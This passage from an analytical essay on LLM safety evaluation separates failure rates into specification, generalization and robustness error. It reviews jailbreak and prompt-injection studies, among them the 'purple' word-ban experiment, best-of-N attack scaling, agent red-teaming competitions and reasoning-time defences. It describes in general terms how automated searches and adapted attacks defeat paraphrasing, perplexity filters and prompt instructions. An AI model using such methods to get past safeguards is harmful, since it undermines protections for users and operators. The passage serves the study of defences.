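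Robustness on training inputs can fail to generalize to new ones. Ford and colleagues trained one network on noisy pictures. It labelled 99.9% of those pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise. More training on the old pictures could hardly have helped, just as more training on the same examples would not help the bank whose examples covered only shares.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, goes further and proposes to count robustness failures as a share of generalization error. Pai's subject is an aircraft emergency braking system in which a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs beside the runway. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the network's generalization error is its probability of failure:

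failure probability = sum over all inputs of (how often the input occurs) × (1 if the network fails on it, 0 if not)

"Generalization error" here means the whole failure rate in use. In the telescoping sum, the term means the increase over the failure rate in training, which Pai calls the generalization gap.

Pai acknowledges that the machine learning literature treats robustness separately, but argues that networks behave in fragile ways because engineers describe the operating conditions inadequately. If glare or a damaged sign can make the network fail, the engineers should have included those inputs, and their frequency, in the description. Standards for conventional airborne software already treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. Pai leaves measuring the robustness share to future work.

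This approach suits a runway because the weather doesn't depend on the network's weaknesses. An attacker searches for those weaknesses and can repeat a rare input once it works, so the input is no longer rare. If the developer fixes that input, the attacker looks for another, as happened when Kim and colleagues searched again on their retrained "purple" model. The engineers could write down how often glare occurs, but not how often each attack will, because that depends on which weaknesses remain.

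The braking system also shows how an attacker can undermine the assumption that errors are independent. The system raises an alert if the network spots the sign in at least six of twelve successive images. If the network misses 12.4% of images independently, the system will miss only about two signs in 10,000. Pai admits that successive images are not independent, and requires the final tests to use realistic sequences. If someone doctored a sign to fool the network, the network might miss it in all twelve images, even if it rarely misses ordinary signs.

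Pai's sum is still correct under attack, provided the frequencies are those of the attacker's inputs. In that sense, generalization and robustness errors come from a single set of failures, but they differ in how the inputs are chosen. The inputs behind generalization error come from a source that doesn't depend on the model's weaknesses, so a developer can collect more examples from it and expect the improvement to last. In robustness error, someone picks the inputs because they make this model fail.

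The same failing prompt can therefore count as generalization error or robustness error, depending on the *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The bank might decide that ordinary customers sometimes send the same question up to three times. A failure that appears within three plain tries would count towards generalization error, and one that takes fifty tries towards robustness error. Another bank could reasonably choose a different limit, but it should do so before testing.

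### Robustness error as a curve

Even with the threat model settled, robustness error depends on how much the attacker spends. For an attack budget *B*, it is

robustness error at *B* = F(attacked with budget *B*, D^) − F(natural, D^)

A single reported value is one point on this curve. In the earlier invented example, the robustness error of 28 percentage points came from comparing fifty tries per attacked prompt with one try per natural prompt. If 12% of the natural prompts fail at least once in fifty tries, repetition accounts for 10 of those 28 percentage points and better-chosen inputs for the other 18. Plotting the natural prompts and the attack on the same graph would show this split at every number of tries.

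The ranking of two attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse with one attempt had overtaken the other by fifteen attempts. A tester who chose between them based on one attempt would have underestimated the risk from a persistent attacker.

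Feng and colleagues also derived a formula for extending the curve. They assume that the chances of success for different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of goals that the attacker has not yet achieved is then approximately

*C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* and α depend on the model, attack, goals and judge. A small α means that many goals hold out for a long time. With 100 attempts per goal, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

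For Opus 4.5, for example, the share of goals the attacker had not achieved fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, so a little over half of them remained. If the same proportion remained after another tenfold increase, the attacker would have achieved 79% of the goals after 1,000 attempts, leaving about 21%. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and it assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method.

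A better attack method can raise the success rate more than extra attempts can. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the new ones. The budget therefore has to include the time people spend designing the attack, as well as computation and access to the model.

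*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model would have faced about 21,000, and even a 0.5% rate would mean roughly 100 successes.

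The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. But this count includes repeated successes at the same goal, so it does not show what share of goals an attacker would achieve in a given number of attempts. Participants could also see the conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers often can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, although more skilled or patient attackers might still succeed more often.

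Attackers can also do some of the work on a different model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. An attacker could therefore need only a few attempts on the target, and counting only those queries would understate the effort the attack took.

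The curve also varies with the model's task, so a single curve for Opus 4.6 would hide the differences between tasks. In the Opus 4.6 tests, attacks on a restricted coding agent never succeeded in 200 attempts. For attacks on an agent using a screen, safeguards lowered the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Developers rarely publish enough to draw such curves. VentureBeat compared the 2026 safety documents of four companies and found that only Anthropic broke down its prompt injection results by number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark, but that ranking alone does not show how quickly attackers' success rate rises with more attempts.

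Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the numbers of attempts in advance, so that a tester can't stop when the results look favorable. Every point on a curve should use the same attack, goals and judge, with only the number of attempts changing. The tester should also not treat a flat stretch of the curve as proof of safety. If each independent attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail more than a third of the time, but at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

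## What banning the word "purple" removes and what it leaves

Kim and colleagues designed an experiment in which specification error cannot occur. They wanted to know whether safety measures fail because developers define unsafe replies badly or because they enforce good definitions badly. Their framework separates defining from enforcing, so a tester can study either stage by making the other perfect. In their tests on DecodingTrust, they made enforcement perfect by using an output filter that applies the benchmark's own definition. To make the definition perfect, they chose a rule with no practical purpose: a reply is unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple".

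Researchers had already used rules that a program can check. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) counts a reply as toxic if it contains a word from a fixed list. But unlike the ban on "purple", that list is a proxy for toxicity, and a cruel reply can avoid every word on it.

The framework assumes that a reply is safe or unsafe regardless of the question. This works for a banned word, but with many real rules, whether a reply breaks the rule depends on the question. For example, "Yes, I would" is investment advice only if the customer asked whether to buy a fund.

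### The experiment

Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 3,552 questions containing the word "purple", on 17 topics ranging from sports to fairy tales. They used 2,841 for training, 426 for choosing the training settings and 285 for the final test. They ran the experiment on three models with 7 billion parameters each: Llama-IT (a version of Meta's first Llama model tuned to follow instructions), Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. All three are small and long out of date, so the results don't measure how current models behave.

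GPT-3.5 also wrote two answers to each question, one with the banned word and one without. The researchers used these pairs for preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer. This training took less than an hour on one processor. When someone asked the trained Llama-IT what red and blue make, it described a colour "intermediate between the two".

Next they ran an automated search for text that, when added to a question, would make the trained model use the word "purple". The search had full access to the model's internal workings and used ten of the training questions. They then added the resulting text to the 285 test questions.

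They responded with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it. For each model they collected 30 attack texts, added 20 of them at random to half of the training questions, and kept the other 10 for testing. They then repeated the search against the newly trained model.

| Defence success rate (%) | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the rule, plain questions | 11.6 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
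| Preference training, plain questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preference training, searched-for inputs | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, plain questions | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, unseen inputs from the earlier search | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, search repeated | 8.7 | 0 | 7.7 |

The perfect scores on unseen attack inputs did not alone show that adversarial training had solved the problem. Those inputs came from searches against the models before that training, so they did not target the new models' weaknesses.

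The 7.7% for Llama-2-chat depends on removing the template that normally formats the model's conversations. With the template in place, the search never got the model to produce the banned word. Someone who has downloaded the model can remove the template, but a customer typing into a company's chatbot usually can't.

Training also made some attacks harder to find, which a success rate doesn't measure. For the original Llama-IT, the search found a working text of 20 tokens in 100 steps. After preference training it needed 100 tokens and 500 steps, and after adversarial training it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. The number of steps didn't rise steadily for Vicuna. The search took about 1,000 steps on average after preference training, and the best attack after adversarial training took 500. On average, a search took about 12 hours on one processor, which is not long for a determined attacker.

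### Defences that act on the input

Kim and colleagues also added three input defences to the preference-trained models. In the first, another model paraphrased each prompt before it reached the chatbot. In the second, the prompt opened with four example questions that the model had declined to answer. The third measured each prompt's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text, and blocked prompts that scored too high. Text from an automated search tends to look like gibberish, so it usually has a high perplexity.

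| Defence success rate (%), range over three models | Plain questions | Original attack inputs | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 100 | 99.6–100 | 10.2–37.5 |
| Example refusals | 100 | 0–100 | 0–6.7 |
| Perplexity check | 100 | 100 | 0–24.2 |

Paraphrasing and the perplexity check stopped almost every original attack input, but both failed against an attacker who took them into account. After the researchers adapted the attack to the perplexity check, almost all the attack prompts looked less surprising than any plain question, so no threshold could have separated the two.

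Telling the models in the system message not to output the word worked little better. Against attack inputs found without that instruction, Llama-IT had a defence success rate of 0.4% and Vicuna 2.8%. Llama-2-chat had a success rate of 86.3%, but this fell to 0.7% when the researchers searched for new attack inputs with the instruction in place.

Each of these defences judges or changes the prompt, while the rule is about the reply. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker can always exploit this mismatch. The results from three defences fit that claim but can't show that it always holds.

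### What is left of the failure rate

Banning "purple" makes the specification error in the telescoping sum zero by stipulation. The written rule and the intended rule are the same set of replies, so D* and D^ are identical and F(attacked, D*) − F(attacked, D^) is zero for any prompts. The order of the steps also doesn't matter, because the tester never changes the rule.

For the adversarially trained models, the terms in percentage points are:

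| Term | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training residual and generalization error | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Robustness error, search repeated | 91.3 | 99.3 | 92.3 |
| Total failure rate under attack | 91.3 | 100 | 92.3 |

The natural and attacked prompts contain the same 285 questions, and the attack only adds text to them, so the robustness term doesn't include any effect from a change of subject.

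A precise rule doesn't guarantee the small generalization error that Kim and colleagues measured. They also tried a different training method, reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded any answer that avoided the word. The definition was just as perfect, yet Llama-2-chat still used the word on 26 of the 285 plain test questions (9.1%). They attribute this to reinforcement learning being notoriously difficult to use.

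With 285 test questions, even the perfect scores are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. The test questions also came from the same generator and covered the same 17 topics as the training questions, so the test can't show whether a model learned a pattern that works only on such questions.

### The test in French

In one test, Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and counted how often the models avoided "violet", the French word for purple.

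| Defence success rate on French questions (%) | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the rule | 17.5 | 23.9 | 36.5 |
| Preference training | 98.2 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Adversarial training | 68.1 | 24.6 | 73.3 |

Preference training carried over well, considering that it covered only an English word. Strictly speaking, this doesn't test the written rule, which permits "violet". A program that searches replies for "purple" would also have allowed "violet". The models learned to avoid something broader than the string "purple", perhaps the colour itself, or perhaps they just learned to give vaguer answers.

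Adversarial training then undid much of this, and in Vicuna's case nearly all of it. Kim and colleagues conclude that training against one kind of attack can make a model worse at handling other changes in its inputs. But part of the drop may come from how they chose their models. Among the preference-trained versions that worked, they picked the ones that scored best in French. They picked the adversarially trained versions by their scores on attack inputs and plain English questions, which did not favour French.

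### Poor generalization or lack of robustness?

Kim and colleagues describe the models' collapse under attack as a failure to generalize. In their view, a fine-tuned model is safe only to the extent that its training generalizes, and an attacker succeeds by finding prompts far enough from the training examples. They identify this failure with the mismatched generalization that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described. If inputs found by an attacker's search are simply new prompts, the 91 to 100 points in the table are all generalization error, and none of them are robustness error.

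The usual meaning of the words doesn't settle the matter. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), researchers use "robustness" inconsistently, often to mean that a model stays stable when someone changes its input within set limits. The attacks on "purple" had no such limits, and when they targeted a trained model, the text they added was usually much longer than the question. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear standard for which prompts count as valid attacks on a language model.

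If the models had failed because training lacked a certain kind of prompt, adding examples of that kind should have fixed the problem for good. In the experiment, adding 20 attack texts to the training did fix the failures on the 10 that the researchers had held back, so the models generalized very well to other texts from the same search. But a new search found different inputs that made the models fail again on nearly every question.

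Training on more ordinary questions didn't stop the search from succeeding either, though the search had to run for longer. A tenth of the training set was enough for a perfect score on ordinary questions.

The kind of prompt that caused failures therefore depended on the models' weaknesses, so "robustness error" is the more useful name.

The case would be stronger if Kim and colleagues had trained for more than one round. They used a single batch of attack texts, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers usually repeats the search throughout training, against the model as it changes. If many rounds had produced a model that no new search could break, the original failures would look more like missing coverage. Time was an obvious obstacle, since 30 searches at 12 hours each take about 360 hours for one round on one model. But a single round is weak evidence for their conclusion that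 adversarially robust enforcement "seems far from realizable".

### What an arbitrary rule adds

Some of the results depend on the rule being about one arbitrary word. The model fails if that word appears, even if the rest of the reply is nonsense. But someone who wants working instructions for a weapon needs a long and accurate reply.

The attacker also knows exactly which output to aim for, which probably makes the attack easier. Kim and colleagues could search directly for inputs that made the reply begin with the banned word, which already breaks the rule. Rando and colleagues explain that no formula measures success for harmful content, so automated searches use a stand-in, such as an opening phrase that agrees to help. A model can produce that phrase and then say nothing useful.

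This may be why automation did so well here. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do. But when Kim and colleagues searched by hand for a prompt that would make the trained Llama-IT say "purple", they found none. If they had tested only handwritten prompts, the measured robustness error might have been close to zero.

### When the banned word is the right answer

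The ban also conflicts with giving a straightforward answer. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that would draw out the word "purple", and found that questions containing it worked best. Llama-IT used the word in over 80% of its answers to those questions, but in half of its answers to questions that only hinted at the colour.

The training answers had to avoid the word even when the question was about something purple. For a question about which character in *Cinderella* wears a purple gown, the preferred answer described Cinderella's transformation and a stunning gown without naming the colour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some answers put avoiding the word ahead of answering the question. By contrast, a model that refuses to help with a weapon doesn't have to give a partial answer.

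The researchers did not measure how much answer quality declined. They discarded only models that had obviously broken down, for example by producing gibberish or the same reply every time. Some versions trained by reinforcement learning gave blank replies, which comply with the ban because they don't contain the word.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how strongly the natural answer pulls against a ban. He gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it in the prompt not to use the expected word. He drew 16 replies to each question, 40,000 in all. For each question he also measured *P*₀, the probability that the model would give that word if nobody had banned it. When *P*₀ was below 0.2, the model broke the ban in 5% of replies. When it was 0.8 or more, the rate was 44%. The fitted curve is

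violation probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀))

which rises from about 5% at *P*₀ = 0 to about 45% at *P*₀ = 1. Individual questions varied widely around it.

Nobody attacked the model in this study, so these failures occurred on natural prompts. The failure rate is probably higher than in normal use because the model had to answer in exactly one word, so it could not reply "the city on the Seine" when told to avoid "Paris".

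Rana's results imply that the failure rate of a word ban depends heavily on the questions. An untrained model would almost never say "purple" when asked about tax returns, but untrained models said it at least 85% of the time when asked Kim and colleagues' questions. The starting rate of 11–15% in their experiment therefore reflects their question set as much as the models.

### Near misses that don't count

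Specification error is zero only because Kim and colleagues count nothing but the lowercase word "purple" as a violation. By their rule, a reply that contains "PURPLE" is safe, and so is one that calls a dress "purplish". When they attacked the adversarially trained Llama-2-chat with its normal conversation template in place, the closest they came to making it break the ban was a reply with the word in mixed upper and lower case. They counted this as obeying the ban, although any reader would recognize the word.

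That decision is fair for a rule with no purpose. But a company that banned a rival's name to avoid mentioning the rival would count the name in odd capitals as a violation. The same replies would then contain specification error, and Llama-2-chat would look less resistant.

A broader ban brings back some difficulties. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using several related words. The ban also covers any word with the same root as a forbidden one. One method used a list of blocked tokens prepared in advance, which sometimes blocked harmless words that happened to share a root with a forbidden word. Checking each word only after the model had finished it avoided this, but the program then had to go back and have the model rewrite any forbidden word.

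### Why a filter solves it

An output filter enforces the ban on "purple" exactly. It would raise every defence success rate in the tables above to 100%, whatever the attacker did, except in the French test, where the word to avoid was "violet". The experiment is therefore evidence about training and input defences. It doesn't show that a system that also checks its output would fail.

The filter works because the rule is about the form of the text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any text of any length, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs the rule forbids. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases and needs one step per character.

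There may be no such algorithm for rules about what a text does. Suppose a rule forbids any program that would delete a certain file. For any program P, we can write a new program that simulates P and deletes the file if P finishes. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. A filter that judged all such programs correctly would therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do in general.

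Amer and colleagues note that if a model's replies have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, although there may be no general method for constructing it. Their proof also doesn't establish how often a filter errs in practice, which could be very rarely, so it doesn't show that filters for realistic rules work badly. But it does show that a precise definition isn't always enough, since the rule about deleting a file is as precise as the ban on "purple".

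### How the conclusion changed

Kim and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion in the first version of their paper, *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition* (2024), arguing that researchers should concentrate on defining unsafe behaviour instead of inventing new ways to enforce definitions. In the experiment, training and input defences had failed even with a perfect definition, while an output filter could not fail. If filtering already solves enforcement, the main remaining problem is the definition.

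This argument works for "purple" because the definition is a program that can run on every reply. A prose definition needs a classifier to apply it, and the first version in effect counts the classifier's failures as flaws in the definition. If the prose is the written rule, those failures are generalization and robustness errors, and enforcement remains unsolved.

The first version also mentions that imperfect enforcement might sometimes make up for a flawed definition. The French results are a possible example, since training on an English word made the models avoid its translation too. The researchers doubted that this would happen reliably, and the drop after adversarial training supports their doubt.

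In the later version, Kim and colleagues call for both better enforcement and better definitions. By then they had tried output filters on real benchmarks, where one classifier rejected most of a model's harmless answers. That result may have made filtering seem a less complete solution. They still expect many meaningful security gains to come from better definitions.

A shorter workshop version, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking with the Purple Problem*, more modestly proposes using the ban to test new enforcement methods. This seems to be the best use of it. A training method said to resist attacks should at least be able to enforce a ban on one word, and a failure can't be blamed on a vague rule.

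### Word bans on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full "purple" experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent studies, by Rana and by Candussio and colleagues, test word bans without an attacker, so they measure generalization error. They don't show whether a newer model trained to avoid a word would still avoid it if an attacker repeatedly searched for a prompt that elicits it.

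Candussio and colleagues used 194 Italian Taboo cards to test Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can reason in writing before it answers. The figures show the share of descriptions that followed the rules of the game. Where two figures appear, the first is for blocking tokens in advance and the second is for checking words as the model wrote them.

| Model | Not told about the banned words | Told in the prompt | Words blocked during writing |
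|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5%, 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5%, 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | – | 97.4% | 92.3%, 87.1% |

Reasoning helped considerably when the rule was only in the prompt. The few remaining violations were all words related to the forbidden ones, never the forbidden words themselves. A model that can check its draft against a list may well do better on natural prompts than the models of 2024, but that is little evidence of how it would handle inputs someone has chosen to defeat the check.

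Blocking the words made gpt-oss-20b with reasoning worse at the game than just telling it the rule did. Almost all the failures under blocking were descriptions that used none of the blocked words but gave away the answer by including the word the other player had to guess. The prompt had never told the models to avoid that word, because the researchers wanted to see how often they would use it.

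## How clear and ambiguous rules respond to the same defences

Reasoning before answering helped gpt-oss-20b keep to a word ban, but nobody was trying to make it break the ban. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning also helps against an attacker, on tasks with clear rules and tasks with ambiguous ones. If the same defence works on clear rules but fails on ambiguous ones, ambiguity may be part of what makes a rule hard to enforce.

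### More reasoning against an attacker

Zaremba and colleagues varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

On the clear tasks, a simple check could decide whether the attacker had won. In some, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked stretch of text written by the attacker, who tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a certain keyword. The researchers also used unambiguous rules from OpenAI's specification.

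The ambiguous tasks came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and were requests for help with misuse, such as plagiarism or phishing. The prompt did not state OpenAI's policies, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about them in training.

On the maths problems, for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate tended to zero as the model's reasoning increased. On the web page task it reached zero in most settings. But a little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. For most settings, the 5% of replies with the longest reasoning also failed more often than typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

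One of the attackers on the misuse requests was another language model, which had up to 25 attempts at each request and learned from its failures. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the grading for this. Early on, the attacker tried removing the harmful purpose from a request, turning a question about hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. OpenAI's policies may allow an answer to the new question, but the automated grader compared the reply with the original request and could still count it as a success for the attacker.

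If Zaremba and colleagues are right, part of the measured failure rate comes from the difference between the grader's rule and OpenAI's. More careful reasoning about OpenAI's rule cannot remove that part. Regrading the same replies under OpenAI's policy would measure it, but they give only examples of the mismatch, not a count.

They compare the problem to a legal system, in which constitutions and common law specify what is allowed and judges apply them. Their experiments test language models as judges and leave the drafting of the law to other research. For a model to respond safely under attack, they list four necessary conditions:

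- The model can separate its context into parts, such as instructions and data.
- A specification exists that settles what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
- The model knows the specification.
- The model can apply it to particular cases, including cases unlike its training data.

They claim only that reasoning helps a model apply the specification. A missing or vague specification leads to specification error, and better reasoning cannot supply what the specification leaves out. Misapplying a good specification leads to generalization or robustness error.

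### Was ambiguity the cause?

The researchers planned the comparison between clear and ambiguous tasks, but part of their evidence that the misuse requests were ambiguous came from reading replies after a defence had failed. When they reworded the requests in the past tense, the success rate of one attack rose from under 5% to as much as 25%, and more reasoning did not seem to help. They then read samples and judged the task "fairly ambiguous". In their example, the model describes how plagiarists used to avoid detection. The grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

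That is a reasonable reading of one reply, but researchers who look for ambiguity only where a defence fails can explain away any failure. It would have been better to have several people judge a sample of replies for every task before the experiment and measure how often they agreed.

The clear tasks also differed from the misuse requests in other ways. A maths problem has one right answer, which the model is good at finding. The attacker could write only inside marked text that the prompt told the model to ignore, whereas on the misuse requests the attacker could write the whole prompt. The rules from OpenAI's specification make a fairer comparison because the attacker could write the whole prompt there too. Zaremba and colleagues report that reasoning also helped on these rules, which supports their explanation, although the rules still covered different subjects.

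More reasoning did help with misuse requests when the attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers combined 35 known attack methods with 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies, and scored each model on the worst tenth of its replies to each request. Scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. This fits their explanation, because an attack that keeps the original request leaves less doubt about whether the answer breaks the policy. But the improvement could also simply reflect the use of fixed attacks. In the "purple" experiment, several defences stopped fixed attacks and then failed against adapted ones, even though the rule was clear.

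The results from human attackers fit less well with a simple division between clear and fuzzy rules. Forty testers, who did not know how long the model was reasoning, tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. Human experts judged the replies. At each level of reasoning, the testers found 20 attacks that worked, and the researchers then tried those attacks at the other levels.

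| Level of reasoning | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Although the policies were fuzzy and the attackers adapted, attacks took about twice as many attempts to succeed at the highest level as at the lowest. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, that chance fell from about 9% to 4.4%, and an attacker with 25 attempts would succeed 68% of the time instead of 91%. This improvement is much smaller than the fall towards zero on the maths problems. It is also uncertain, because each average is based on 20 successes and the three middle levels hardly differ.

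Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open-source models. They raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000. At the higher limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and protected a secret key in 80% of cases, up from 60%. More reasoning barely changed the results on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

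Wu and colleagues suggest ambiguity as one plausible reason. Another may be that the prompt did not state the misuse policy, since they attribute the improvement mainly to prompts that explicitly told the model what to do, such as to follow no other instructions in the data. A test that also stated the misuse policy in the prompt would help to separate the effect of a vague rule from that of an unstated one.

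They also found that the benefit depends on what counts as output. When they judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, longer reasoning made every kind of failure more common, because each extra token is another chance to write something forbidden. One model's success at resisting planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. A rule such as "never reveal the key" is therefore clear only once the developer has decided whether it covers the reasoning, which some products show to users.

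Even with explicit policies, reasoning did not always help models resist attacks in a large public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios, each with stated policies and criteria for a successful attack. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason made it only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini. The competition did not vary reasoning as systematically as Zaremba and colleagues did, but it had many motivated attackers who were free to adapt.

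### A rival explanation: familiar inputs

Image classification is a difficult case for the ambiguity explanation. A picture in a standard test set has a definite label, so a simple check can show whether the model got it right. Yet more reasoning helped only a little when Zaremba and colleagues tried altered pictures on a version of o1 that accepts images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that attack success fell from 46% to 39%.

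A different condition comes from the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation at the time of answering helps more when the components of the attacked input are closer to the model's training data. A model that cannot make sense of an altered picture cannot follow an instruction about it either, however long it reasons. Training on altered pictures makes their components familiar, so the model can then apply its instructions to them.

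To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three small models that take images and text. LLaVA had no training on attacked images, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot. The attacker had full access to each model and altered a picture step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong description. As a crude way of adding computation, the researchers stated the correct description in the prompt, told the model to trust it over the picture, and repeated the statement up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed when it could make large alterations.

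| Model | No statement | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

Only Delta2 gained much from the repeated statement. When the researchers limited the attacker to smaller alterations, closer to those in FARE's training, the repeated statement also helped FARE, raising its result from 18.8 steps to 27.2. The instruction was the same in both cases, so its clarity cannot explain the difference.

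McDonald and colleagues also had the models reason in writing about 200 pictures that other researchers had already altered. Reasoning raised LLaVA's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, FARE's by 9.5 and Delta2's by 11. They count only the gains of FARE and Delta2 as statistically significant. But LLaVA's gain was just six pictures smaller than FARE's, so this evidence is weaker than the step counts. The experiments also concern images and mostly small models. Text attacks often arrange ordinary words in unusual ways, and it is not obvious how to measure their distance from the training data.

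The two explanations are partly compatible. RICH concerns a model's ability to read an input and apply a rule to it, an ability that Zaremba and colleagues also list as necessary. The explanations differ on what limits the benefit of reasoning once the rule is clear.

### What each account predicts for a clear but unfamiliar rule

Suppose a developer tells a model never to use a seven-letter word. A program can check this rule, but the model has probably never trained on it. If ambiguity is the obstacle, more reasoning should drive the attacker's success towards zero, whatever inputs the attacker uses. If RICH is right, reasoning should help against an attacker who writes persuasive English, but much less against one who inserts strings unlike anything in the training data. Training the model on such strings should then make reasoning more useful, which the ambiguity account gives no reason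 to expect.

| | Attack in familiar language | Attack with unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | Both accounts: reasoning helps | Ambiguity: reasoning helps. RICH: it helps little |
| Fuzzy rule | Ambiguity: it helps little. RICH: it helps | Both accounts: it helps little |

The evidence doesn't consistently favour one account. With a clear rule and unfamiliar inputs, the image results support RICH. But Zaremba and colleagues also attacked the maths tasks with "soft tokens", strings of numbers that they optimized directly and fed into the model in place of words. Ordinary text never produces such inputs, yet more reasoning helped on nearly all of these tasks. The attack still succeeded with enough soft tokens. With fuzzy rules and familiar language, more reasoning helped against human testers but not against the automated attacker.

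In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence, from training instead of reasoning time. They trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. The training rules, such as "include the word 'kiwi'" or "never reveal this PIN", were all simple enough for a short program to grade. The researchers left out tasks such as misuse requests, which a program cannot grade objectively. Throughout training, a second model searched for messages that would make the current version fail, whereas Kim and colleagues had trained their "purple" models on a single batch of attacks.

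Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human attackers who adapted to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The training also carried over to ambiguous rules. With a written safety policy in the prompt, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became no less helpful on those tests. It did slightly worse in general conversation, winning 66% of comparisons with an older model, down from 71%.

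So ambiguity alone cannot explain many of the original failures on the safety policy, because the training included no ambiguous cases that might have clarified the policy. The model had been failing to apply the parts that were clear enough. Either account is consistent with this, since the training taught the model to apply specifications more reliably and also made the components of attacks more familiar. A more direct test would be to run the trained and untrained models on rules neither had seen, at several levels of reasoning.

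### Forbidding only one thing

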